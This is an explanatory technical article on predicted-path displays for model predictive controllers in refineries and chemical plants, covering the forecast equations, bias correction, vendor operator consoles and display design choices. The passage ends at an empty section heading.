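# Predicted-path displays for model predictive controllers and learned controllers

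## What a predicted-path display is and what operators use it for

A predicted-path display is a screen in an industrial control room that plots a plant's past measurements and their predicted future values. The predictions come from a model predictive controller, a type of automatic controller common in oil refining and petrochemicals. It uses a mathematical model to forecast the plant's behavior before each adjustment. Since the controller already computes this forecast, displaying it takes little extra work. Practitioners recommend showing it because it may help operators understand the controller better and notice sooner when it goes wrong. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often compute no such forecast, and it is an open question whether a simulated future can take its place.

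### The controllers and the operator

A distillation column, for example, separates a light liquid from a heavier one by boiling the mixture in a tall vessel. Steam heats the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, part of which flows back down the column as reflux. Increasing the steam removes more of the light component from the bottom product, and increasing the reflux removes more of the heavy component from the top product, but each adjustment disturbs both products.

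The lowest level of control consists of single-loop controllers, mostly of the PID type (proportional, integral, derivative). One of them measures the steam flow, compares it with a setpoint, and moves the steam valve according to the error's size, accumulated total and rate of change. It receives no information about the purity of either product. Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) note in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* that a large plant has hundreds of such loops. A person or another system has to choose their setpoints.

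Model predictive control (MPC) does this for many loops at once. A controlled variable (CV) is a measurement the controller is meant to hold at a target or within limits, such as the temperature on one tray, which stands in for purity. A manipulated variable (MV) is something the controller may change, here the setpoints for steam and reflux. A disturbance variable (DV) is a measured influence that the controller cannot change, such as feed composition or the temperature of the air cooling the condenser. Every minute or so, the controller forecasts each CV out to its prediction horizon, perhaps two hours for a column, and optimises a sequence of future MV changes. It then applies the first change, takes new measurements and starts again.

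An application with two MVs and a few CVs would be small. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2021) describes the controller on the catalytic cracking unit of the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia, which has 44 manipulated and disturbance variables and 64 CVs, too many for any operator to keep all their interactions in mind.

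Operators are still in charge. They can narrow or widen the limits on any variable, remove a variable from the MPC's control, or switch the MPC off, in which case the PID loops keep running and operators change the setpoints by hand. Plants deliberately place MPC above a separate PID layer, which, Elnawawi and colleagues explain, lets operators turn the MPC off if it behaves erratically.

Reinforcement learning produces a different sort of controller. A training algorithm lets a trial controller act, usually in a simulator, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts the controller towards actions that scored higher. The resulting controller, called a policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the current plant state to an action. For the column, it takes in temperatures and flows and outputs new steam and reflux setpoints. Many policies contain no list of future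 moves and no forecast of the tray temperature, so they give the console no predicted path to draw.

### What the screen shows and what the operator wants to know

Picture the trend for the tray temperature. A vertical line marks the present. To its left run the last two hours of measurements, and to its right runs the planned path, which is the forecast of the temperature if the controller carries out its whole current plan. Horizontal lines across the full width mark the high and low limits. Underneath, on the same time axis, a second panel shows the steam setpoint, first as the steps the controller has already made and then as the move plan, the steps it would make from now on. Only the next step is firm. The controller will recompute the rest a minute later, and anyone who reads the whole staircase as a commitment has misread it. (Real consoles differ a good deal in how much of this they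 draw.)

The move plan shows operators what the controller is about to do with each MV, and the planned path shows where each CV will go, provided the model is good. Operators also use the display to see whether anything will cross a limit, and when. Forty minutes' warning of a high temperature leaves time to cut the feed or telephone the unit upstream, much more time than an alarm at the moment of crossing would leave.

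It is hard to tell from the display whether a path near a limit is a problem, because an MPC in a refinery usually runs at limits on purpose. An economic optimiser sits above the part that plans the moves and picks the most profitable resting value for each variable, called its steady-state target. The optimiser is normally a linear program, whose solutions always lie on constraints. Elnawawi and colleagues describe human operators as keeping a wider safety margin and finding it very hard to hold a plant against five or ten limits at once. A path that climbs to a limit and flattens there may therefore look uncomfortable to an operator who would have stopped well short, but it is often the controller working as designed. The same explanation does not cover a path that crosses the limit.

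Operators also have to decide whether to leave the controller on, which they can't do from any single curve. They have to compare the forecast with what they expect the plant to do, and decide which to believe when the two disagree.

### Why current readings are not enough

All of this matters more because plants respond slowly. Suppose the operator of the column wants the tray two degrees hotter and raises the steam flow by one tonne per hour, which is exactly the right amount. Nothing happens for ten minutes (the dead time). The temperature then approaches its new value with a time constant of thirty minutes, so it covers about 63 per cent of the distance in the first half-hour of movement. Nine minutes after the change, the reading has not moved. If the operator concludes that the increase was too small and adds another tonne per hour, the temperature will eventually rise by four degrees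 instead of two.

Extending the trend by eye is not much help either. At twenty minutes the temperature has risen by just under 0.6 °C and is climbing at about 0.05 °C a minute. A straight line at that slope gives a rise of about 4.4 °C at minute 100, but the true rise is 1.9 °C. The current reading and its slope don't show how much of the response to past moves is still to come, which determines the outcome. In a real column, responses to several MVs and DVs are under way at once, each with its own delay.

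People do predict, and with practice some of them do it well. In *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, a report for NASA, Warner (1969) compares the skill to tossing a ball at a target. The thrower's mental model is good enough over a short distance but gets worse as the flight gets longer, which is one reason to throw hard. An operator cannot speed up a distillation column's response in the same way, so operators usually make an adjustment, wait for the trend to appear, and adjust again. Each round takes at least one dead time.

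### Predictor instruments before MPC

Engineers had proposed a display for this problem more than twenty years before MPC appeared in refineries around 1980. The idea came from H. Ziebolz and H. M. Paynter, whose paper on a "two-time scale" computing system appeared in the proceedings of the National Electronics Conference in 1954. According to *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, a paper from the early 1980s by Clark, Banks and colleagues, Ziebolz and Paynter proposed running two simulations of a vehicle or process. One ran in real time, while the other started from the present state and ran much faster to predict the future. An automatic controller would compare that prediction with the desired future and remove the difference. The scheme did not involve a person, so in some ways it is closer to MPC than the displays that grew out of it are.

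Charles Kelley presented a "predictor instrument" for human operators at a conference in 1958 and described it for control engineers in a 1962 article, which Clark and colleagues quote at length. It used an analog computer wired to simulate the controlled system. Instruments on the real system set the computer's starting conditions, the computer ran ahead to predict the system's future behavior, and a reset circuit returned it to the present to begin again. In Kelley's example, the computer resets fifty times a second and runs at 500 times real speed, so each cycle covers about ten seconds of the future (9.98, because resetting takes a moment). An oscilloscope or similar indicator displayed the result. The operator's actions during those ten seconds were unknown, so a component that Kelley called the programmer supplied an assumed control action.

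Clark and colleagues wanted the same thing for nuclear plants, and they sketched a display for the water level in a boiling-water reactor that would look familiar to an MPC engineer. It shows forty seconds of measured level on the left and forty seconds of forecast on the right. A line across the top marks the level at which the turbine trips, and another near the bottom marks the level at which the reactor shuts down. In their illustration, the level is sinking slowly because the operator has not quite matched the feedwater to what the reactor needs. The operator overcorrects, sees the consequence at once in the forecast, and eases the control back until the predicted curve levels out, so most of the trial and error happens on the screen.

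A predicted-path display's forecast depends on what it assumes about future inputs, and Warner classified the designs by that assumption. On-line prediction assumes that the operator keeps the control where it is now. Off-line prediction assumes some change, for instance that the operator returns the control to neutral after a short lag. In exploratory prediction, a special case of off-line prediction, the operator tries an input on the model alone and sends it to the plant only when the predicted result looks right. These three types show operators the consequences of their own actions. In Warner's remaining category, supervisory prediction, a human monitors a plant under automatic control, so the fast simulation has to model the automatic controller as well as the plant.

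An MPC forecast belongs in that last category, but it doesn't require a separate imitation of the controller. The controller already contains a move plan, and the planned path is the model's response to that plan. An MPC can also supply the free response, which is the forecast of a CV if the controller makes no further moves. This curve is much like Warner's on-line prediction. The difference between the two curves is the predicted effect of the controller's future moves.

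Operators use a predicted path differently when the controller chooses the actions behind it. Someone steering with Kelley's instrument who disliked the curve could move the control and watch the curve change. A column operator did not choose the moves behind the planned path and may not know the reason for them. An operator who dislikes that path can change a limit, take a variable away from the controller, or switch the controller off. Clark and colleagues expected a predictor display to help a reactor operator greatly under manual control, but thought the operator would hardly notice a difference in automatic mode. The second expectation looks wrong, or at least incomplete, for MPC, because the operator has to judge the controller's plan in automatic mode.

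### Why operators switch the controller off

*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) gives the fullest account of how that judgement goes wrong. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, who worked at Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia, write that an operator who does not understand the MPC's control actions may turn it off each time, and perhaps leave it off for the rest of the shift. One cause is that MPC moves the plant's inputs differently from the way the operator, or the old single loops, would.

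Their example is the dryer of a paper machine. Two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at the size press, partway along the machine, and at the reel, where the finished paper is wound. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. Under two single loops, the first pressure brings the size-press moisture back to its setpoint, but the second pressure reaches its high limit and the reel moisture stays off target. Under MPC, the second pressure also reaches its limit, but the controller then uses the first pressure to take the size-press moisture below its setpoint, which brings the reel moisture closer to its own. To an operator used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted and spoiled a measurement that was fine. Forbes and colleagues point out that this system has only two inputs and two outputs, and that larger ones are much harder to explain.

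A predicted path would have partly helped. It would have shown in advance that the size-press moisture was going to settle below its setpoint, so the result would not have looked like an accident. But to understand why, the operator would also have needed to see that the second steam pressure was stuck at its limit and to know that the first steam pressure affects both moistures. Forbes and colleagues therefore recommend showing predicted values as one of several measures, along with highlighting the active limits and talking through simple cases of correct but surprising behaviour.

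The account rests on professional experience and gives no counts, so it is unclear how often any of this happens. Ranjan and Kaisare cite it when they say that operators prefer to switch MPC off, commonly because its moves differ from theirs or because they cannot follow its moves and go back to the manual control they know. This is firmer than the original account, which mostly describes what an operator may do. Ranjan and Kaisare also say that few studies have tried to measure the difficulty, and they built their testbed to do so. It simulates two chemical reactors and a separator, with nine measurements and nine valves, controlled by PID-type loops and a supervising MPC. Experimenters can introduce disturbances and failures while the software logs every keystroke and mouse movement.

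Operators are sometimes right to switch the controller off. Ranjan and Kaisare note that its actions can be completely inappropriate during failures and disturbances, and that plants sometimes run in conditions the controller's designers never allowed for. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* treats an operator's complaint as something to diagnose. The controller may be working correctly and the operator may need training, or the controller's priorities may no longer match the plant's objectives, or one of its models may be wrong or missing. A specialist quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* (2012) says that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations, and that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the manipulated variables once it is out of service. An operator who has left the controller on for months may therefore be poorly prepared to take over when it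 needs switching off. Forbes and colleagues describe operators who yield all responsibility to the MPC and blame it for every problem in the process.

A display that only persuaded operators to leave the controller running would keep them from switching it off when its plan is strange but correct, but it might also make them leave it running when the plan is wrong. Operators need help telling these cases apart. For much of MPC's history, they have had to do so from tables of numbers, as Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues found when they analysed the work of MPC operators in *The MPC elucidator* (2002). Nearly two decades later, Elnawawi and colleagues reported that popular commercial packages still often relied on static tables and message logs.

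## How a model predictive controller computes the paths it can display

Every curve on a predicted-path display comes from the calculation that the controller repeats at each sample. The controller measures the plant, corrects its model against the measurements, forecasts where each CV is heading, calculates where each variable should settle, plans the moves that would take it there, makes the first move and starts again. A console can draw three things for a CV from this cycle: the free response, the steady-state target and the planned path. These correspond to the three questions that each cycle has to answer, according to Qin and Badgwell (2003) in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*: where the process is heading, where it should go, and how best to drive it there.

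### Reading the plant and correcting the model

The controller collects the current value of every CV, MV and DV, and a status flag for each. The flags can change what the forecast contains. If an operator has taken over the steam flow, the controller can no longer adjust it but can still treat it as a measured disturbance. If the sensor for a less critical CV fails, some products substitute the model's prediction for the missing reading, according to Qin and Badgwell. A console that plots the controller's value for that CV then shows model output where operators expect measurements.

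The controller then adjusts each CV's new forecast, a step called bias correction. It takes the CV's current reading, subtracts the value it predicted for this moment one sample ago, and adds the difference to every point of the forecast. *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes*, a chapter by Liu and Sharma on controllers built with Aspen Technology's software, describes this as shifting the whole forecast curve up or down until it meets the measured value. The chapter defines the error with the opposite sign, as prediction minus measurement, so a console that follows its definition will show a negative "prediction error" when the measured value is above the forecast.

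### The forecast equation

Most industrial controllers use a linear model that engineers fit to test data. They step each MV up and down on the running plant, typically 8 to 15 times, and record how every CV responds. The result for each MV-CV pair is a step response, a list of numbers S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on. S(i) is the CV's total change i samples after the MV rises by one unit and stays there. The list ends after N samples, usually 30 to 120, when the CV has settled.

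For one CV and one MV, the corrected forecast in Seborg and colleagues (2011), in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*, comes to this:

y(k+j) = S(1)·Δu(k+j−1) + S(2)·Δu(k+j−2) + … + S(j)·Δu(k) + f(k+j) + b

Here k is the present sample and j counts samples into the future, from 1 up to the prediction horizon P. The forecast value of the CV is y(k+j). Δu(k) is the change the controller makes to the MV now, and Δu(k+1), Δu(k+2) and so on are the later changes in its move plan. The bias b is the gap between the latest reading and the model's value for it. The remaining term, f(k+j), carries the effect of everything the controller or the operator did to the MV in the past:

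f(k+j) = S(j+1)·Δu(k−1) + S(j+2)·Δu(k−2) + … + S(N−1)·Δu(k+j−N+1) + S(N)·u(k+j−N)

The last term uses the MV's level N samples before the forecast moment, which is long enough ago for its full effect to have arrived. (Both y and u count from a starting steady state, so zero means "where the plant began".)

Setting all the future moves to zero leaves f + b, the free response. Seborg and colleagues call f the "predicted unforced response", and Liu and Sharma refer to an open-loop prediction. Keeping the future moves gives the planned path.

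The equation works because the effects of separate moves add up in a linear model. Liu and Sharma give an example in which raising the MV by one unit raises the CV by 1, 3, 4.3 and then 5 units over successive samples. If the controller raises the MV by one unit and lowers it by two units two samples later, the CV goes to 1, 3, 2.3, −1, −3.6 and finally −5. The third value, 2.3, is the 4.3 from the first move minus the 2 that the second move has produced so far.

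With several MVs, the forecast for a CV is the sum of its responses to all of them. One distillation model in the Seborg chapter has three inputs and four outputs, so it consists of twelve step responses, each 120 minutes long. DVs enter in the same way, except that the controller does not choose their future values, so the forecast usually holds each one at its current value. A forecast made at three in the afternoon therefore does not account for the air cooling in the evening, unless someone has modeled that disturbance.

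### Solving for the steady-state targets

The far end of the free response is the value at which the CV would settle if the MVs stayed put. The economic optimiser starts from there and looks for a better resting place. Elnawawi and colleagues write its linear program as a choice of steady-state changes in the MVs that will

minimise c(1)·ΔMV(1) + c(2)·ΔMV(2) + …

where the change in each CV has to obey

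ΔCV(n) = K(n,1)·ΔMV(1) + K(n,2)·ΔMV(2) + …

and every variable has to stay within its limits. The cost c(i) is what the plant loses by raising MV number i by one unit, and it is negative if raising that MV makes money. K(n,i) is the steady-state gain from MV number i to CV number n, which is the value at which the step response for that pair levels off. No time appears anywhere in this problem. It fixes where each variable should end up and contains nothing about how long the journey takes.

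When no solution satisfies every limit, the optimiser keeps the MV limits and gives up CV limits in an order that engineers set beforehand. For Aspen's software, Liu and Sharma suggest ranks 1 to 99 for safety and environmental limits and 300 to 399 for product quality. The optimiser satisfies the limits with lower numbers first. A steady-state target drawn outside its limit is therefore deliberate, and it shows the operator that the controller predicts it cannot hold that limit.

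The target can also jump when a linear program computes it. Qin and Badgwell warn that noise or model error can make the program's solution jump from one set of limits to another. Many products instead use a quadratic program, whose solution can lie away from the limits and tends to jump less.

### Solving for the move plan

With the targets fixed, the controller looks for the sequence of moves with the lowest total cost. Qin and Badgwell found that one general formula approximately described all the products in their survey. For a single CV and a single MV, and in its usual squared form, it is

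cost = Σ { q·[y(k+j) − r(k+j)]² + t·s(k+j)² }, summed over j = 1 to P,

plus Σ { w·[u(k+j) − uₛ]² + m·[Δu(k+j)]² }, summed over j = 0 to M−1.

The first bracket is the distance between the forecast y and the desired path r, which may be a fixed target or a gradual approach to one. The slack s is the amount by which the forecast crosses a limit. The third term measures how far the MV is from its own steady-state target uₛ, and the last term penalises any movement of the MV. P is the prediction horizon, and M is the number of future moves in the plan. The tuning weights q, t, w and m set how much each kind of error matters. The optimiser must also keep the MV and the size of each move within hard limits.

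Products don't have to use all four terms. Several omit the movement penalty and get gentle moves by specifying a gradual path r instead. Many CVs have no setpoint, only a high and a low limit, so the first term is zero while the forecast stays between them. A planned path that drifts within its limits without approaching any particular value may therefore be normal.

Liu and Sharma write that the controller plans 8 to 14 future moves for each manipulated variable (MV), spread over about half the time the plant takes to settle. The forecast holds the MV constant after the last move, so the steps in the lower panel of a display end well before the curve above them does.

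A model predictive controller may work out a dozen moves, but it applies only the first and then replans. Seborg and colleagues explain that replanning lets it use each new measurement straight away, whereas the later moves would rest on old readings.

### Two cycles by hand

In this example, a column's temperature eventually rises by 2 °C for each extra per cent of steam, covering a fifth of the remaining distance in each sample. Its step response is S(i) = 2(1 − 0.8ⁱ), which runs 0.40, 0.72, 0.98, 1.18 and on towards 2. The plant is at rest at 80 °C. Running the column hotter earns more money and the high limit is 83 °C, so the optimiser sets the target at 83 °C.

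No earlier changes are still taking effect in the plant, so the free response is a flat line at 80 °C. To keep the arithmetic short, the controller in this example uses a simple rule from the Seborg chapter instead of the full cost function. It makes a single move, sized so that the forecast meets the target at one chosen time, here late enough for the temperature to have settled. The free response ends 3 °C below the target, and each per cent of steam raises the settled temperature by 2 °C, so the move is +1.5%. The planned path is 80 plus 1.5 times the step response: 80.60, 81.08, 81.46, 81.77, 82.02 and so on to 83.

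The controller raises the steam by 1.5% and waits one sample. The model's value for the temperature is now 80.60, but the thermometer reads 80.90. The gap is 0.30, and bias correction adds it to every remaining point:

| Forecast after the second reading (°C) | 1 sample ahead | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free response before correction | 81.08 | 81.46 | 81.77 | 82.02 | 82.21 | 83.00 |
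| Free response after correction | 81.38 | 81.76 | 82.07 | 82.32 | 82.51 | 83.30 |
| Planned path | 81.32 | 81.66 | 81.92 | 82.14 | 82.31 | 83.00 |

The top row is the rest of the old planned path. The controller has made the only move in that plan, so the move's remaining effect now counts as the effect of a past move. After correction, the free response ends at 83.30, which is 0.30 too high, so the controller plans a move of −0.15%.

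The controller is cutting the steam while the temperature is still 2.1 °C below its target. An operator who can see only the reading and the target on the trend could reasonably think the controller is moving the steam in the wrong direction. The corrected free response explains the cut, because it shows the temperature rising past 83 °C if the steam stays where it is.

The planned path also depends on tuning. If the controller had been tuned to reach 83 °C after exactly five samples, its first move would have been +2.23%. The planned path would have passed through 83 °C at the fifth sample and continued to 84.46 °C, because a one-move plan doesn't include a later reduction in steam. The controller would start reducing the steam at the next sample, so the temperature would not follow the tail of that curve. Two of the commercial products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed planned only one move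 for each MV. A display designer needs to know how many moves the plan holds before deciding how much of the path to draw.

### What bias correction assumes about the future

In the example, a single reading raised both the next point of the forecast and its settled end by 0.30 °C. That is right only if whatever caused the gap keeps adding exactly 0.30 °C. Seborg and colleagues explain that the correction is equivalent to assuming that an unknown disturbance is added to the output and stays constant over the whole horizon.

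There is seldom reason to believe this assumption literally. It remains in use because it takes little computation and eventually gets the resting point right. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, note that the method is optimal only for a disturbance of this kind, but that it removes steady-state offset (a lasting gap between a CV and its target). The controller keeps making adjustments as long as the corrected free response ends away from the target.

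It also helps with a poor model. Seborg and colleagues simulate a process with a gain of 5 and a time constant of 15 minutes, and forecast it 15 minutes ahead with a model that has a gain of 4 and a time constant of 20. The corrected forecasts come out much closer to the actual response than the uncorrected ones. What the correction can't do is anticipate. In the version of the simulation with a perfect model, an unmeasured disturbance starts to affect the output about ten minutes in, and for the next 15 minutes the corrected forecasts are no better than the uncorrected ones, because the controller made them before there was any gap to correct. (How far real plants stray from their forecasts, and why, is the subject of a later section.)

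New designs still hold the estimated disturbance constant over the prediction horizon. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden, 2026) does this in a controller that forecasts directly from recorded plant data without fitting a model first. The paper excludes plants with integrating behaviour. The standard example is a tank, whose level keeps rising as long as more flows in than out. For such a plant, the estimator cannot separate a constant disturbance on the output from the plant's own accumulated drift, so controllers need a different correction.

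### State estimators and nonlinear models

Suppose the extra 0.30 °C came from an unmeasured source of heat, equivalent to 0.75% of steam, that appeared at the same moment as the controller's first move. After one sample it has raised the temperature by 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 °C, which is the gap in the example, but its effect is still growing and will reach 1.5 °C. The correct free response therefore ends at 84.50 °C, and the right move is −0.75%. A controller with bias correction will eventually make the same total change, through successive cuts of 0.15%, 0.12%, 0.10% and so on as the gap widens. Qin and Badgwell describe the general result as sluggish rejection of disturbances that enter at the process input.

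A state estimator can do better than bias correction. It keeps a running estimate of the internal condition of the process, including things no instrument measures, and divides each new gap between measurement and prediction among possible causes. ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified* names Kalman filters and moving horizon estimators as the established methods, and puts estimation first in the control cycle, where it supplies the starting point for the forecast. Bias correction is an extreme setting of a Kalman filter that attributes the whole gap to a disturbance on the output and does not correct the estimated state of the process. Because it treats measurement noise as a real change in the output, a reading that is 0.30 too high by chance raises the entire forecast by 0.30, while a well-tuned filter passes on only part of that error.

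An estimator can change the shape of the displayed forecast, whereas bias correction only moves it up or down. The forecast still depends on an assumption about the future. In the general disturbance model that Qin and Badgwell give, each estimated disturbance stays constant from one sample to the next, whether it acts on the output or inside the process. Estimators were rare when Qin and Badgwell collected their data around 2000, and only two products used a Kalman filter for this purpose. Liu and Sharma report that the nonlinear controllers in Aspen's current DMC3 software use an extended Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear models.

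Nonlinear models change how the controller computes its predictions as well as how it corrects them. If one per cent more steam raises the temperature by 2 °C at 80 °C but only 1.5 °C at 90 °C, the controller can no longer add up fixed step responses. Strand's 2012 lecture *MPC in Statoil* outlines how the Norwegian oil company's in-house software handles this. At the time, 11 of the company's roughly 90 applications used nonlinear models. The software first runs the nonlinear model forward to get an open-loop response. It then adds a small step to each planned MV move in the model to get local step responses, solves a quadratic program with them as it would for a linear model, and runs the nonlinear model again with the new plan. It repeats this until the answer stops changing much.

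According to Strand's slide, the open-loop response in this scheme assumes that the MVs will follow the optimal plan from the previous sample, whereas the free response defined above freezes them. The old plan is a sensible starting point for a nonlinear calculation, since it is probably close to the new one. But a designer who labels the software's "open-loop" curve "if the controller makes no further moves" will have mislabelled it.

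### Which question each curve answers

The free response shows where the plant will go on its present setpoints if an operator switches the MPC off. In the example, if the operator switched it off after the second reading, the temperature would continue toward 83.30.

The steady-state target is the value the controller is moving the variable toward. Elnawawi and colleagues list it among the four values that matter for following the economic optimiser, along with the measurement and the two limits. The target doesn't indicate when the variable will reach it, so if it is drawn as a horizontal line across the future half of a trend, a viewer can easily mistake it for a prediction that the variable will be there soon.

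The planned path shows how the variable will move toward its target and whether it will cross a limit on the way. In the example, it differs from the free response by only 0.06 °C at the next sample and by 0.30 °C once the temperature has settled. The path should normally finish at or near the target. Qin and Badgwell report that one product, DMC-plus, switches itself off if its plan ends too far from the steady-state targets.

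### The planned path as part of the reason for the move

The optimiser minimises a cost that depends on the forecast y(k+j), so it chooses a predicted path along with each move plan, and the screen shows the path it chose. A different forecast would generally have led to a different move. A separate simulation, run afterwards to illustrate a decision, has no such effect on the decision. This difference is the main issue in a later section on how to get a forecast from a learned controller.

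The temperature path shows only part of the reason, however. It omits the weights, the prices in the linear program and the other CVs whose forecasts went into the same cost function. In a controller with sixty CVs, the reason for a steam cut may be in a curve that the operator doesn't have open.

The console should draw the path predicted from the moves the controller will actually make. Predictive functional control (PFC), one of the algorithms in Qin and Badgwell's survey, first solves the problem without constraints and then clips any manipulated variable (MV) value that exceeds a hard limit. After clipping, the path from the unconstrained solution no longer matches the moves sent to the plant, so the software has to run the clipped moves through the model again before the console draws the path.

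## Choosing what to draw: what existing consoles show

A controller may compute all of these curves without displaying them. The operator screens that vendors have documented mostly show much less than the standard textbook drawing of MPC, which has measurements to the left of a vertical line and a predicted output and a staircase of future moves to the right. That drawing may be partly why people commonly say that commercial MPC packages show operators every predicted path and every planned move. *Advancing System 800xA* (Gallestey, Lundh and colleagues, 2014) uses such a drawing to introduce ABB's controller, and *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) includes another. Both drawings illustrate the algorithm, not an actual console.

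### What each product shows

An operator usually works with a controller through a faceplate, a small window that holds the readings and buttons for one control block. Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014) has the most detailed description of an MPC faceplate. It is a guide to a controller for up to ten MVs and ten CVs in the PCS 7 control system. The faceplate has a bar for the current value of each CV and, to its right, bars for the free response at five points in the prediction horizon. These bars show roughly where the CV would go without further moves, but not the planned path.

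Engineers get much more from a separate configuration tool, which draws full curves for every CV and MV after a simulated setpoint change. It can also repeat the simulation with random variations in the model to produce a family of curves. A curve turns grey if the optimiser failed to find a solution at some point and the software clipped the unconstrained solution instead. These curves come from a test that the engineer sets up, not from the running plant. Siemens admits that the result windows are difficult to read for large processes and advises engineers to close them and work from a page of thumbnails. The example in the guide has only five CVs and six MVs.

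Emerson's DeltaV system has two MPC products, MPCPro and MPCPlus, that differ in what they draw. In an undated thread on Emerson's user forum, *is it possible to display the control horizon in MPC operate Pro?*, a user wants to watch a controller's plan on a real plant before turning it on, but the MPCPro screen shows a prediction but no move plan. Lou Heavner replies that the move plan appears automatically in MPCPlus and is not available in MPCPro. The user then tries MPCPlus and finds it there. A forum answer is weaker evidence than a manual, and a later release may have changed this. According to Emerson's automation blog, Heavner is an advanced automation consultant who typically adds buttons to the operator graphics that open the MPC display. On such a project, operators can open the forecast with one click from the screens they use all day.

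Honeywell's RMPCT controller later became Profit Controller. *Apparatus and method for visualization of control techniques* (Morrison, Shende and colleagues, 2012), a patent Honeywell filed in 2007, describes an operator faceplate with three bars for each CV or MV. The bars show the last measured value, a future value and the steady-state value against the high and low limits, which reduces the whole forecast to two numbers. Clicking on the faceplate can open more detailed pages, including some with tuning and optimisation functions. The display Honeywell shipped may differ from the patented one, although Morrison and colleagues note that some of the detailed pages may be standard displays in Honeywell's Experion system.

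ABB's 800xA system generates its MPC faceplates automatically. According to Gallestey and colleagues, the faceplates serve both the operator and the engineer, and only authorised users can reach the controller's internal parameters. Simulation happens in a separate engineering tool. Neither their article nor ABB's undated product page, *800xA APC*, mentions a forecast among the faceplates' contents, so a buyer would have to ask ABB whether they show one.

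The evidence on AspenTech concerns an older product, DMCplus. Elnawawi reports that it spread information about the controller's health over many static tabs and sheets. The current DMC3 software computes the open-loop prediction that Liu and Sharma describe, and SEPTIC, the in-house software of the Norwegian company Equinor (formerly Statoil), also computes one, but this does not prove that either program displays it. Much of the evidence on the other products is also more than ten years old, and a 2026 release of any of them may draw more. Anyone approving a display should look at the installed version while logged in as an operator.

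### The MPC Elucidator

The most thorough attempt to design a better screen is the MPC Elucidator. Guerlain and colleagues designed it after their task analysis found that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not support operators well in monitoring, diagnosing or adjusting an MPC. Three of its four designers also hold a Honeywell patent, filed in 1999, for what appears to be the same design: Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer (2005), *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same*.

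According to the patent, when existing screens show a value and its limits as text, the operator has to work out mentally how close the value is to its limits for each variable. Trend plots avoid this but take up so much room that people end up looking at them one after another. Some consoles also had a table of the gains between MVs and CVs, which the inventors considered useful for diagnosis, but generally only engineers consulted it often.

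The new design puts everything on one screen with three regions. The first is an overview that reduces each variable's recent history to a small line icon with one of seven shapes, such as flat, rising steadily, or rising ever more slowly. The line is black when the variable is within its limits, yellow when it is close to one and red when it is outside. The icons sit inside simple pictures of the plant's equipment, so a healthy plant shows flat black lines and a disturbance shows up as a cluster of bent ones. The second region is a matrix of MVs against CVs, with a small gauge for each variable. Clicking an icon highlights the variable's row or column in the matrix and shows its details in the third region.

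The forecast is in this third region. A plot shows the variable's past and predicted future on a time scale that operators can stretch or shift, next to a gauge with the same vertical scale. Operators can drag the limits on the gauge. Before committing to a new limit, they can press a "What If" button, and the controller runs one calculation with that limit and displays the predictions. This is close to what Warner called exploratory prediction, except that the operator tries out a limit instead of a control movement.

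Two decades later, Elnawawi and colleagues heard from industry contacts that plants had not adopted the Elucidator as widely as expected. They give no numbers or reason. Plants may have been put off by the cost of replacing a working console, or by something about the design itself. Either way, anyone who copies the design can't cite wide use as evidence that it works.

### Free response or planned path

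In the column example from the previous section, the free response after the second reading ended at 83.30 °C, and the planned path ended at the high limit of 83.00 °C. An operator who saw only the free response would expect the temperature to exceed the limit and might cut the steam by hand just as the controller was about to do so. If the console showed only the planned path, the operator would see no problem, but also no reason for the controller to cut the steam.

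A less obvious drawback of the planned path is that it will normally finish near the target whether or not the model is any good, because the optimiser chooses moves that make the forecast end well. A planned path that stays inside the limits is therefore rather weak evidence that the plant will do so. The optimiser has no such influence over the free response. The free response is also easier to check, because an engineer can hold the MVs still and see whether the plant follows it.

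The choice also depends on the controller's mode. Morrison and colleagues explain that Honeywell's controllers have a "warm" mode, in which the controller runs without changing any MV. The planned path then includes moves that won't be made, so only the free response is a forecast of the plant. The move plan may still be worth drawing in this mode because it shows what the controller would do before anyone lets it change an MV, which was the Emerson user's reason for wanting it.

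In automatic mode, the planned path seems the better main curve because it includes the moves the controller will probably make. The free response can be a fainter line that the operator turns on when a move looks odd. When the controller is off or warm, the main curve and its label should change to the free response, since showing the same line as "prediction" in every mode will be wrong in at least one of them.

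### Which variables to show

Elnawawi and colleagues report that the refinery controller at Burnaby has 104 variables, although their breakdown of 44 and 64 adds up to 108. Each variable has four trends: the measurement, the steady-state target and the two limits. By their count, that makes over 400 trends that someone may have to investigate when something goes wrong, and none of them is a forecast. Showing a free response and a planned path for each of the 64 controlled variables would add another 128.

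No screen can hold all that, and users cannot compare trends systematically once they spread over several pages, so a display has to select. The simplest selection is a fixed list of variables that the engineers consider critical. Operators learn where everything is on such a list, but it will sometimes leave out the variable that matters that day. The patent by Guerlain and colleagues also allows a list that changes automatically, for instance to show whichever variables are near or outside their limits. A predicted-path display could also include any variable whose planned path crosses a limit within the horizon. This would give operators early warning, but the list would rearrange itself when they are busiest.

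Another approach starts from the variable the operator is worried about. Elnawawi and colleagues give a sample gain table with six MVs and eight CVs, and suppose that the seventh CV breaks its upper limit. Only two MVs affect it, but they also affect four other CVs, any of which might be the reason the controller moved the two MVs. A page showing all the variables in this group would include seven of the controller's 14. Elnawawi and colleagues call this search naive because it ignores what people know about the process. They would also remove the variables that play no part in the optimiser's current solution.

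A workable compromise is a short, fixed list that stays in the same place, with an area beside it for the neighbours of whatever the operator selects. Predicted limit crossings elsewhere can appear as a count or a flag.

### How far ahead to draw

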